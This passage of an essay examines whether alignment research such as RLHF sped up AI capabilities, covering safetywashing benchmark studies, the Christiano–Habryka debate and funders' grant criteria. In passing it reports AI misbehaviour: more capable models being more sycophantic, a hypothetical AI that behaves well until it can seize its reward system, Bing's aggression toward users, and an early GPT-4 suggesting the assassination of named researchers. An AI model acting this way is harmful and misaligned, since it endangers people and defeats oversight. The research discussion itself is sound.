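Whatever the mechanism, the practical gains may be large. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with leading companies' greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Other things changed in those years, so the timing doesn't prove that reinforcement learning was responsible. If it was, the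 main cause was probably training on checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the same speed-up may not have occurred on tasks whose results are hard to check, and for those tasks developers rely on human preferences.

### Do alignment benchmarks measure anything except capability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared many models instead of two versions of one. They asked whether the models that score well on safety tests are simply the most capable ones. If so, a company could train a bigger model and use its better safety scores to present ordinary progress as progress in safety, which they call safetywashing.

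Their method has three steps.

First, they collected each model's scores on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. These scores form a table, the benchmark matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to have the same average and spread, so that tests with more varied scores wouldn't count for more.

Second, they reduced each row to one number. If $z_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of model $i$ on test $j$, its capability score is

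$$C_i = \sum_j w_j\, z_{ij}$$

where the weights $w_j$ are the ones that spread the models out as much as possible, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Statisticians call this combination the first principal component. It works well here because models that are good at one test tend to be good at the others. Among the 26 chatbots in the main analysis, this single number accounted for about 71% of all the variation in the scores.

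Third, they ranked the models by capability and again by each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agree. With $n$ models and no ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose that five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in safety. Four of them have moved by one place, so the squares add up to 4, and $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$.

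Ren and colleagues give their results as percentages. They arranged all the safety scores so that higher means safer. A negative percentage therefore means that more capable models tend to score lower on safety.

| Safety test | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Rejecting common misconceptions | 81.2% |
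| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation, as graded by an AI judge | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning votes from users who compare two anonymous chatbots | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people of different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Calibration error | Confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes when information is missing | −37.3% |
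| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer that the user seems to want | −66.8% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are the two tests of alignment with human preferences, which RLHF trains for. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and by this standard MT-Bench is as much a test of general ability as they are. Some of the best models that had never been trained as chatbots scored higher on MT-Bench than many chatbots did. Ren and colleagues conclude that such tests mostly measure capability, which makes sense because people prefer correct, clever answers.

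The results at the bottom of the table are a reason not to dismiss safety testing altogether. By this measure, more capable models were more sycophantic. Ordinary progress won't fix such problems and may aggravate them, so research on them is less likely to be capabilities research presented as safety research. But a low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good, since one that scored models at random would also have a correlation near zero.

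Changing only the scoring formula can change the result. A model that is 90% sure of its answers and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both have a calibration error of zero. The Brier score, a popular alternative, averages the squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. On simple yes-or-no questions, the first model scores 0.09 and the second 0.24. Lower is better, so the first model gets credit for being right more often. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for calibration error.

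These correlations don't prove that alignment research makes AI more capable. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but teaching a child to read doesn't make the child's feet grow. Similarly, a larger model may score higher on both capability and alignment, but improving its alignment may not change its capability.

Across models, TruthfulQA scores track capability closely, with a correlation of 81.2%. Yet when OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-4, the model's TruthfulQA score rose a lot while its exam average rose by 0.3 points. OpenAI had not checked whether the RLHF training data contained any TruthfulQA questions, which could have inflated the gain. If GPT-4 is typical, a test that is poor for comparing the safety of different models can still be a reasonable way to measure one technique's effect on one model.

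### Later benchmark studies

The broadest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), supports some of these findings and complicates others. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. They too found that some groups of safety tests, including those on ethics and bias, were more closely related to capability tests than to one another. The pattern held for models released both before and after October 2024.

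In one of their examples, from a test for bias, models are told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that just reasons badly. As models get better at reasoning, their scores on this test improve, even if their biases haven't changed. Some companies report this test as their only measure of bias.

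Desai and colleagues also found that tests tend to agree when they use the same format, such as multiple choice or grading by an AI judge. In their main analysis, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. This weakens some of the 2024 results. The version of TruthfulQA that Ren and colleagues used is multiple-choice, like many of the ability tests, so its high correlation may partly reflect skill at answering multiple-choice questions. This explanation doesn't work for MT-Bench, because an AI judge grades it and none of the 12 ability tests.

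The other weakness of these studies is that there are few models to compare. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four safety tests for AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks. In an early analysis of seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

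With the 26 models in the main analysis by Ren and colleagues, a rank correlation has to be about 0.4 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The true threshold is higher because models from the same company aren't independent. The correlations for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are safely above 0.4, but those for Discrim-Eval and the ambiguous BBQ questions are not, and the MACHIAVELLI result isn't far beyond it.

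Wang and colleagues also found that whether a safety test tracks capability can depend on the scoring method. In one of their tests, a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. Models with more general knowledge tended to be better at recognising the unsafe records, but general knowledge had little correlation with recognising the safe ones. The test's official score is a poor measure of either ability, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have outscored five of the 21 models that completed the test.

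### Testing one method at a time

It is more useful for a funder to ask about a particular technique than about models in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a test for this in 2022. To check that a technique improves safety by more than would have happened by default, they want researchers to measure how much it improves both the chosen safety score and scores that reflect general capability. They both later worked on the study of safetywashing, so the two papers are not independent.

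Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, which means getting a model to detect inputs unlike its training data. An image classifier trained on a thousand kinds of object, for instance, should be unsure when it is shown anything else. They plotted many classifiers by their accuracy on ordinary images and their skill at detecting anomalies. More accurate classifiers were generally better detectors, but some methods improved detection well beyond what the trend would predict, with little change in accuracy.

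We can write the idea as a formula. If a method raises the safety score by $\Delta s$ and the capability score by $\Delta c$, and if a one-point gain in capability normally comes with a gain of $m$ points in safety, then the extra safety is

$$\Delta s - m\,\Delta c$$

Suppose that $m$ is 0.5. A gain of four points in accuracy would then normally bring two points of detection, so a method that adds exactly those amounts has added no extra safety. A method that adds three points of detection and no accuracy has added three points of extra safety.

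Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that training on human preferences for summaries, answers and code can amount to making a model more intelligent, because users prefer smarter models. They suggested teaching models about more lasting values instead, such as friendship and knowledge. Yet RLHF might pass their test. In GPT-4, it improved safety a lot as measured by TruthfulQA, and barely changed capability as measured by the exam average. But if capability is measured by how often users prefer the model's answers, InstructGPT suggests that RLHF adds a lot of it, since people valued the gain from RLHF more than the gain from making the model a hundred times larger. A researcher who chose the capability measure after seeing the results could therefore make RLHF look like mainly a safety improvement or mainly a capability improvement.

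The remedy is to measure several kinds of capability, including long tasks, and to compare the method with what a company would otherwise have used. Bai and colleagues made part of that comparison and found that a good prompt improved programming performance slightly more than RLHF did. Few other studies make this comparison, and a technique that looks like a large advance over an untrained model may be only a small advance over a well-prompted one.

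Even a perfect result would not give a funder $d$, the number of days in the formula $V = b - r\,d$. A higher test score brings dangerous AI closer only if it changes what developers do next, for example because the better model helps them build its successor. Test scores also leave out any investment that RLHF attracted by making ChatGPT a better product. Estimating $d$ requires looking at what companies did with the technique and what they would have done without it.

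The test also works only for methods that researchers can apply to a model, such as RLHF, adversarial training and some interpretability tools. A theorem about what it means for an agent to have goals, or a new explanation of why neural networks learn what they learn, yields no before-and-after scores to compare until someone builds something from it.

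## The history of RLHF: how much did alignment research speed up AI?

RLHF is the best case for estimating $d$, the number of days by which a piece of alignment research brings dangerous AI closer, because the people who developed it have explained what they did and why. Most of them wanted to make AI safer. About five years after their first paper, OpenAI used the technique to train ChatGPT. In early 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led much of the work, argued online with critics about how much harm RLHF had done. He guessed that his own work on it had brought powerful AI a few days closer. Oliver Habryka, who runs a forum for discussing AI risk, gave figures that imply the technique as a whole had brought it a month or two closer.

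### From a safety blog to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, funded some of his early writing through a grant to support *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*.

Christiano's early essay *Efficient feedback*, on Arbital, describes a practical problem in training a system to answer questions. People can write good answers for the system to imitate, but then it gets no credit for a good answer that differs from theirs. Or people can score the system's own answers, but they have to keep supplying new scores as the system changes. Christiano suggested training a second program to predict the scores. He also thought comparing answers might work better than scoring them one at a time, because a scale would need constant adjustment as the answers improved. RLHF later used both ideas.

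Christiano cared about this because he thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge its actions and train it to do what they would judge well. He expected simple versions of this to have problems, because people can't judge everything and a system might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. But most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 weren't interested in those problems, because they thought human judgements were too expensive to train on. He wanted to remove that objection so that people would start on the harder problems.

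He joined OpenAI full time in 2017. He considered testing the method with feedback from a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him to use real people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software to play Atari games and control simulated robots while people judged less than 1% of its behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements, each a choice between two video clips, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for a good backflip by hand, but the backflip it produced was clumsier.

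The stated reason for the research was safety. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) warns that a hand-written goal that is even slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that others had already trained machines on human feedback, and claimed only to have made the approach work on much harder tasks. DeepMind's safety team took part in the project. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) then turned the idea into a general plan for alignment, in which a system first learns what its user wants and then learns how to achieve it.

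Applying the method to language models took longer than Christiano had hoped. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who later introduced the kind of training behind the GPT models, helped him build a prototype, but it didn't look promising enough to continue. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around the same time, saw RLHF as a first step toward debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges. In 2018 he started a larger team. It had to build a lot of software for training language models, and it finished its first RLHF project in 2019.

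When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team. A follow-up paper in 2020 improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Some of the team then began applying it to products under Ryan Lowe and became a separate group, which produced InstructGPT. Christiano left in early 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 paper at DeepMind, succeeded him. Christiano had a doctorate in learning theory (Filan, 2021), so a researcher trained at the basic end of the field had run one of its most applied projects.

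According to Christiano, another OpenAI team, under John Schulman, built ChatGPT, which the company released in November 2022. So alignment researchers developed RLHF and helped bring it into products. Their effect on AI progress is harder to judge, because someone else might have done the same work a little later.

### Estimates from days to months

Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer (0.3% of four years is about 4.4 days). He called these figures wild guesses, and they include his early work on training language models, not all of which was RLHF.

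Habryka started from ChatGPT instead. He estimated that it had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. When Christiano called this unreasonable, Habryka explained how the figure fitted with the size of the industry:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023, including what large companies spent internally, was perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion.
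2. About half of that could vary with market conditions and the success of products.
3. Products accounted for about half of the variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion.
4. An effect of $10 billion would therefore be 8% to 20% of what products could explain.

He found that plausible for ChatGPT, the most successful AI product so far. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, and called it the fastest-growing consumer application they could recall.

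Christiano's complaint was that if one product had such a large effect, then all the other causes of AI investment would add up to far more than the actual variation. He later pointed out a flaw in this objection himself. Independent effects partly cancel out, so it is their squares that add up. If $n$ independent causes each push investment up or down by $s$, the typical variation in the total is

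$$s\sqrt{n}$$

A hundred causes of $10 billion each would therefore produce a typical variation of only $100 billion, and ChatGPT could easily be one of those causes.

Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting investment, he said he could probably accept an increase of 2% to 5%. They still disagreed about how much sooner general AI would arrive as a result. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT drew in would go more directly into building general AI than most AI investment, so each dollar might do three to five times as much to speed it up. He also saw some chance that ChatGPT had made competition between companies much more intense.

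| What the estimate covers | Whose estimate | How much closer it brought powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| A 2–5% rise in AI investment | Christiano | 1–2 weeks, or less than a week if it lasted only one year |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| ChatGPT's effect through investment and competition | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |
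| RLHF's share of that effect, at one half | Implied by Habryka's figures | 4–8 weeks |

The last row is based on Habryka's claim that RLHF was responsible for at least half of ChatGPT's effect. Its figure is roughly ten times the one Christiano gave for himself, partly because it covers a whole technique rather than a single researcher. A funder deciding whether to hire one more person needs an estimate for a single researcher, while a funder deciding whether a field should exist needs one for the whole technique.

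Christiano also had a general reason to expect small effects. If a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored spillover, he thought they would speed up progress by less than 1%, because they wouldn't be trying to. Even adding 10% more capability researchers might speed it up by only about 3%, since researchers duplicate one another's work and computing power is limited. He admitted that the details of a particular case could override this argument. The details of RLHF are the most likely to do so, since it was used in the best-known AI product.

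Both men accepted that alignment research can be worth doing even if it speeds up AI somewhat. In a related discussion, Christiano proposed multiplying the speed-up by some exchange rate and subtracting the result from the safety progress, which is the same calculation as $V = b - r\,d$. At $r = 1$, his own work would have been worthwhile if it did as much for safety as the whole field normally does in a few days. On Habryka's figures, RLHF would have needed to do as much as the field does in a month or two.

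### Would somebody else have done it soon?

Habryka saw little sign that anyone else was about to develop RLHF. GPT-3 had been available for well over two years when ChatGPT appeared, and Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory he knew of that had set up its own RLHF training. He didn't count Anthropic as independent evidence, because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

Christiano thought Schulman would have used RLHF on language models anyway. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano saw training them with rewards as a natural next step. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercial AI. An RLHF team with no connection to Christiano's circle would persuade Habryka that the work would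 have happened anyway.

That is a reasonable test, but the years before ChatGPT can't settle it, because companies had less reason to develop RLHF while their models were too weak to sell as assistants. Christiano thought his team did the work before it mattered commercially, and that others would have done it once it did. But Habryka recalled him arguing before ChatGPT that if a lack of RLHF were holding back products, more companies would already be working on it. ChatGPT's success is evidence against that argument. Christiano also thought the AI field was persistently slow to notice the value of training larger models, so it could have been slow to notice RLHF's value too.

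A commenter argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because others would have developed RLHF anyway, or sped up AI. Christiano answered that most research matters by making something happen earlier, and that the benefits and harms of being early can differ in size. For example, if a company would have developed RLHF for language models in 2023 without alignment researchers, then safety researchers had it four years early, from 2019, and could spend that time studying how it fails. If companies had little use for it until late 2022, their products improved only a few months early.

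This works only if safety researchers use the extra years well. Christiano thought the best argument against the value of his work was that they mostly couldn't. Debate and similar methods, which build on RLHF, didn't work well on models as weak as GPT-3. He had expected these methods to become interesting on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they needed. In hindsight, the field could have spent those years on problems it could study with small models, then adopted RLHF when someone else developed it.

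### Would simpler training have been enough?

Without RLHF, a company could still have trained a chatbot to imitate good conversations. Christiano thought a ChatGPT made this way would have had a very similar effect. Habryka thought RLHF gave developers much finer control, especially in stopping a chatbot from saying the offensive things that had ruined earlier chatbots. Christiano blamed those failures mainly on weaker underlying models.

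Two OpenAI models seemed to offer a direct test of RLHF against imitation. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate examples written by people and the model's own most highly rated answers. It trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning, as in standard RLHF. In comparisons Christiano had seen, text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount. One participant who used OpenAI's models most days agreed, and said the big improvement had come with text-davinci-002.

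The comparison has several problems. OpenAI trained each model on the best data it had at the time, so the two may have learned from different examples, and participants weren't sure that the models had the same original training either. Also, text-davinci-002 had already learned from human ratings, since its developers had people rate the model's answers and trained it on the best ones. Some people would call this a form of RLHF. At most, comparing the two models shows the value of adding a reward model and a reinforcement learning algorithm, not what a chatbot would have been like if nobody had worked on learning from human judgements.

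The big improvement with text-davinci-002, by contrast, overstates the effect of fine-tuning. Users compared it with an older, weaker GPT-3 base model, so part of the gain came from better pretraining.

For comparison, Habryka pointed to Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which appeared in February 2023 and soon behaved aggressively toward users. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method instead of RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, a company could sell a chatbot trained with RLHF but not one trained with the nearest substitute. Tests on ordinary questions might miss this difference, because companies worry most about how their chatbots will behave when people try to provoke them.

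This comparison is weaker than the first, since it depends on a guess about how Microsoft trained Bing. Bing could also search the web, and some users deliberately planted pages for it to find. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. He said it repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, even though neither had been through RLHF. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Bing using only more imitation training, Bing would still fail much more badly than ChatGPT.

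The two comparisons are compatible if RLHF mainly prevents a model's worst answers and does little to improve its good ones. One commenter suggested this, and added that companies decide whether to release a chatbot largely by its worst answers. In that case RLHF could have had a large commercial effect while making little difference to scores on tests of ability, as happened with GPT-4's exam results.

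The other obvious explanation for ChatGPT's success was its interface. OpenAI's earlier models were mainly for software developers, while anybody could type a question into ChatGPT for free. Christiano thought the public had also failed to notice how much models had improved since GPT-3, and was bound to notice by the time GPT-4 came out. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a 2026 article by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes GPT-3.5, the model underneath ChatGPT, as capable of fluent conversation, and attributes such abilities to the original training. A participant who had tested text-davinci-002 in conversation doubted that the interface was the main reason, because he or she had found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out. But ChatGPT may also have been able to take in more of a conversation at once, which has nothing to do with RLHF.

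According to Christiano, Anthropic trained a very similar chatbot long before ChatGPT and deliberately used it for research without attracting public attention. So RLHF alone didn't start a race. OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT to everyone was also necessary, and Christiano thought critics of spillover should object to that decision instead of the research. That is a good point about blame, but a funder can rarely control what a company later does with a technique.

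### Does delay help?

Christiano doubted that withholding RLHF would have gained much time, even if it had slowed companies down at first. If models seem less useful than they could be, companies spend less on them. But the unused potential, which people who study AI call an overhang, builds up, and when somebody finds out how to use it, investment and progress jump. Christiano preferred that the training run that produces transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because companies that still spend little can increase their spending very quickly.

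Suppose, to use invented numbers, that holding back a technique delays progress by ten days now, and that companies later make up seven of them. The net delay is three days. But the seven lost days come at the end, when researchers have the most capable systems to study and when Christiano expected most of the useful safety work to happen. If a late day is worth twice as much to safety as an early one, the delay adds ten early days and removes the equivalent of fourteen, so it does more harm than good.

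A commenter replied that people could instead use the delay to agree not to rush ahead, so there would be no catching up. The commenter also doubted that the later period would be so good for safety, since more advanced AI would help reckless people too and would be harder to trust. Habryka was more worried about the number of competitors. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the labs then in the lead, and that AI would be harder to regulate once both companies were committed to it. Someone else suggested that regulation might instead become easier, because large companies often support rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and because sudden advances frighten the public into supporting regulation.

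Christiano limited the overhang argument, which could otherwise justify almost any capabilities research. He defended only work that makes models more useful as a by-product of solving an alignment problem. He opposed building larger models sooner just to study their dangers, partly because that would speed up AI much more and partly because safety researchers could do the same studies later.

At least one overhang has since appeared. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had original training of almost the same quality, but o3 was far more capable. The potential to reason at length already existed, and progress was rapid once OpenAI started training for it. This supports Christiano's claim that unused potential builds up, but it doesn't show that withholding RLHF would have created an overhang of the same size, or that companies would have made up most of the lost time.

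### Reinforcement learning since ChatGPT

When Christiano and Habryka argued, reinforcement learning was mostly a way to turn a language model into a polite assistant. It has since become a main source of new capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes it as the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless. He was responding to OpenAI's proposal that companies limit AI development based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training.

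Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of this measure with an index of overall capability:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text but scored lower than both reasoning models. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning.

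In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi concludes from OpenAI's figures that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens in that period, which may distort the comparison. The first stage of training has been improving quickly again since late 2025.

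Kaplan also argues that better algorithms have contributed most to the growth of capabilities in recent years, although he still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, which is less than outsiders had assumed. If good ideas matter this much, a few safety researchers with a good idea could affect capabilities out of proportion to their numbers, which weakens one of Christiano's reasons for expecting little spillover.

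But RLHF is only one of many "better algorithms", which range from more efficient text prediction to training on maths problems. GPT-4o had already been trained with RLHF, so adding RLHF can't explain why o1 and o3 did so much better. Those models learned mainly from answers that a program could check. In OpenAI's account of their origins, which doesn't involve human preferences, researchers noticed that GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, a by-product of its first stage of training. They then trained later models to do more of it.

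The newer method goes against one of the original reasons for RLHF. Some safety researchers had hoped RLHF would move AI companies away from automatic rewards, such as points for winning games or proving theorems, because they thought a system trained on human judgements would be less dangerous. Companies adopted RLHF for chatbots, then went back to automatic rewards to train models to reason.

The main technical advances did not depend on RLHF, but it probably still helped indirectly. Irving's team built tools for running reinforcement learning on language models, and OpenAI's staff gained years of practice with it. ChatGPT's revenue and fame also made it easier to pay for later work.

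Even a small contribution of this kind could matter more than Christiano's few days. Epoch AI puts the speed-up in capabilities after April 2024 at 90%. Suppose, for simplicity, that reasoning models caused the whole change, and that RLHF brought it forward by $T$ days. During those days, progress was 1.9 times its old speed instead of 1, so AI gained 0.9 old-speed days of progress for each of them. At the new speed, that much progress takes

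$$d = \frac{0.9}{1.9}\,T \approx 0.47\,T$$

days. If experience with RLHF brought reasoning models forward by one month, it brought powerful AI about two weeks closer. If it brought them forward by a week, the effect was about three days. Nobody knows the real value of $T$, and it could be close to zero. But the 2023 estimates could hardly have included this effect, and it can only be added to them.

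### Other alleged cases

Critics have named other examples of alignment research that advanced capabilities, but none has as clear a connection to a major product as RLHF does. In the related discussion, one participant told Christiano that safety researchers produce an unusual share of the field's most valuable ideas, and predicted that interpretability would be the next example. The participant cited a December 2022 paper on H3, a new design for language models. H3's designers tested it on small artificial tasks, including one based on "induction heads", which interpretability researchers had identified in existing models. Induction heads are parts of a network that continue a pattern by finding where it occurred before.

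Ideas did spill over here, since people who wanted to understand networks gave a useful test to people who wanted to build better ones. But a test is a small part of a new design, and the designers might have found another one. A critic of RLHF in the same discussion, who wanted safety researchers to avoid spillover as far as possible, could not name any leading model that had become more accurate because of interpretability. Christiano was less sure that interpretability was harmless, and expected any work that really explained what models are doing to have some effect on capabilities.

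Christiano thought that people worried about safety had sped up AI mostly by helping OpenAI train much larger language models, most importantly GPT-3, earlier than others would have. They did this deliberately, expecting a large advance in capability, so it isn't spillover from alignment research. But it matters to funders who support people instead of projects, because someone who enters the field to work on safety may later decide that building a more powerful model is the best way to help.

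Some of the feared cases are still hypothetical. One commenter imagined researchers studying how an AI might behave well until it can seize control of its own rewards. To make the experiment realistic, they also reward the AI for exploring its surroundings. It learns far more than before and eventually takes over the reward system, as they predicted. The researchers have demonstrated a danger but also shown that rewarding exploration makes an AI more capable, though the commenter acknowledged that this particular lesson is already well known. Christiano replied that researchers don't need to invent stronger methods for such experiments, because they can put a weak system in a situation where it has a reason to misbehave.

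Whether robustness research has spillover into capabilities depends on what counts as spillover. Training an image classifier to resist deliberately misleading pictures tends to lower its accuracy on ordinary ones, so by the usual measure it makes the system less capable. But Christiano pointed out that unreliability keeps companies from using AI in many products, so a method that fixed it would be worth a lot of money. He said the same about getting models to stop confidently stating falsehoods.

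RLHF had unusually high commercial value. It addressed a fault that every customer could see, cost little compared with training the original model, and came from researchers at a company with a model to sell. Most alignment research lacks at least one of these features, so RLHF is a poor guide to the average project. But a funder can check for all three before making a grant.

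## Funders' rules and arguments: toward applied alignment work or away from it?

Funders rarely ask for such checks. In 2025 the UK government and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) published detailed criteria for alignment grants. Neither set of criteria covers whether a project might make AI more capable.

### What funders ask of applicants

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research over five months. Some of the money was for techniques that would work on AI agents near human level, and the rest was for techniques that might still work on AI far beyond human level. Open Philanthropy thought the second kind would require fundamental research into how AI systems behave.

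The accompanying guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), covers 21 research areas. The funder marked eight as favourites, and most of these involve experiments on existing models. It set a high bar for proposals in three others: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on AI risk (including the nature of agency), and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. The funder said these three areas are promising in the abstract but have made little progress, and that its staff might not recognise a good proposal. Theorists also had to check that real neural networks don't commonly violate their claims.

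So the funder leaned toward practical work, but not because of spillover. The guide contains no rule against capability gains, and some of its suggested projects could produce them. One is to find and remove the parts of a model that are just "noise", so that a test of dangerous capabilities shows everything the model can do. The funder asked some researchers to measure how much capability a model would lose with a safer method or design, but not how much a method might add, although the same tests could measure both.

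In one area, making small models do more of their reasoning in readable text, researchers must go further than companies already have reason to go. This requirement tests whether companies would do the work anyway, and it might indirectly limit spillover. But a team that goes beyond what companies are doing may also discover something they missed.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs a fund called the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists topics roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, without ranking them by importance. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, assessors first consider whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team can deliver it. Applicants should think about risks, but only as part of feasibility. To be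 actionable, a project should have clear outputs. Under the same criterion, applicants should consider how the project fits the needs of industry or regulators, so usefulness to an AI company can count in its favour.

AI companies also help pay for the fund. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among its supporters, and mentions venture capital for "commercial alignment solutions". Each supporter may judge full applications by its own criteria, so one of them could still turn down a project because of spillover. The first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, though the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. The institute's smaller *AISI Challenge Fund* offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000 and explicitly requires that the research would not otherwise happen.

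Coefficient Giving did discuss spillover in a later call, for AI that helps people forecast and reason well. Its *Request for Proposals*, which closed in February 2026, acknowledged that these projects might speed up AI by producing useful training data or by encouraging developers to compete on benchmarks. Coefficient Giving still thought the net effect would probably be good. It planned to spend only $8 million to $10 million, on particular tasks instead of fundamental improvements to models, and it expected the tools to make AI more transparent and better calibrated. It also tried to avoid rewarding work that would make models more agentic or deceptive.

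The Long-Term Future Fund, another source of AI safety grants, has closed. *Closing the LTFF*, by one of its managers, explains that few similar funds existed when it started in 2017, but that other funders now run large programmes. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the successor will support early-stage projects and aims to be fast and "tolerant of failure". Early-stage grants are the hardest to check for spillover into AI capabilities. For example, the Future of Life Institute supported Christiano's essays on his blog years before RLHF improved any product.

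*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and should exceed $1 billion in 2026. The forecasting call could describe its scale as modest because its planned spending was about 1% of that. The whole programme is too large for its spillover to be excused on the same grounds.

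Larger grants also change who would have to check projects for spillover. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's larger RLHF team in 2018. A funder that supports a whole organisation doesn't choose each experiment, so if anyone screens Resolution's projects, it will mostly be Irving and his colleagues.

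### A survey of alignment researchers

In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers who had grants. About 70% disagreed with the statement that alignment research should not be done if it might also advance capabilities. Most also disagreed that alignment and capabilities are mutually exclusive goals. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be noticeably more hostile to capabilities work than the survey found.

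The sample wasn't random, because it included only people with grants who chose to answer. Even a random sample of 100 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Researchers who had left the field because they were worried about spillover would be missing, and some respondents might have lost their funding under a strict rule. AE Studio also has a stake in the subject, since it promotes research that advances both alignment and capabilities.

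The survey's wording matters more than its sample size. Someone who wanted funders to reject half of all proposals because of spillover could still disagree that every project that might cause spillover should stop. So the survey is fair evidence that few funded researchers want such a ban, but not of what they want instead.

### Four responses to spillover

A funder could leave applied work to the companies whose products it improves. Guest and colleagues come close to this view, although they want public funders to avoid commercially useful work rather than all applied research. Revenue from better products pays for the next model, and a more useful model can also help a company's researchers build it. Making a model more helpful can also add to the danger directly. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless.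 When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, the model suggested assassinating leading people in the field and named them.

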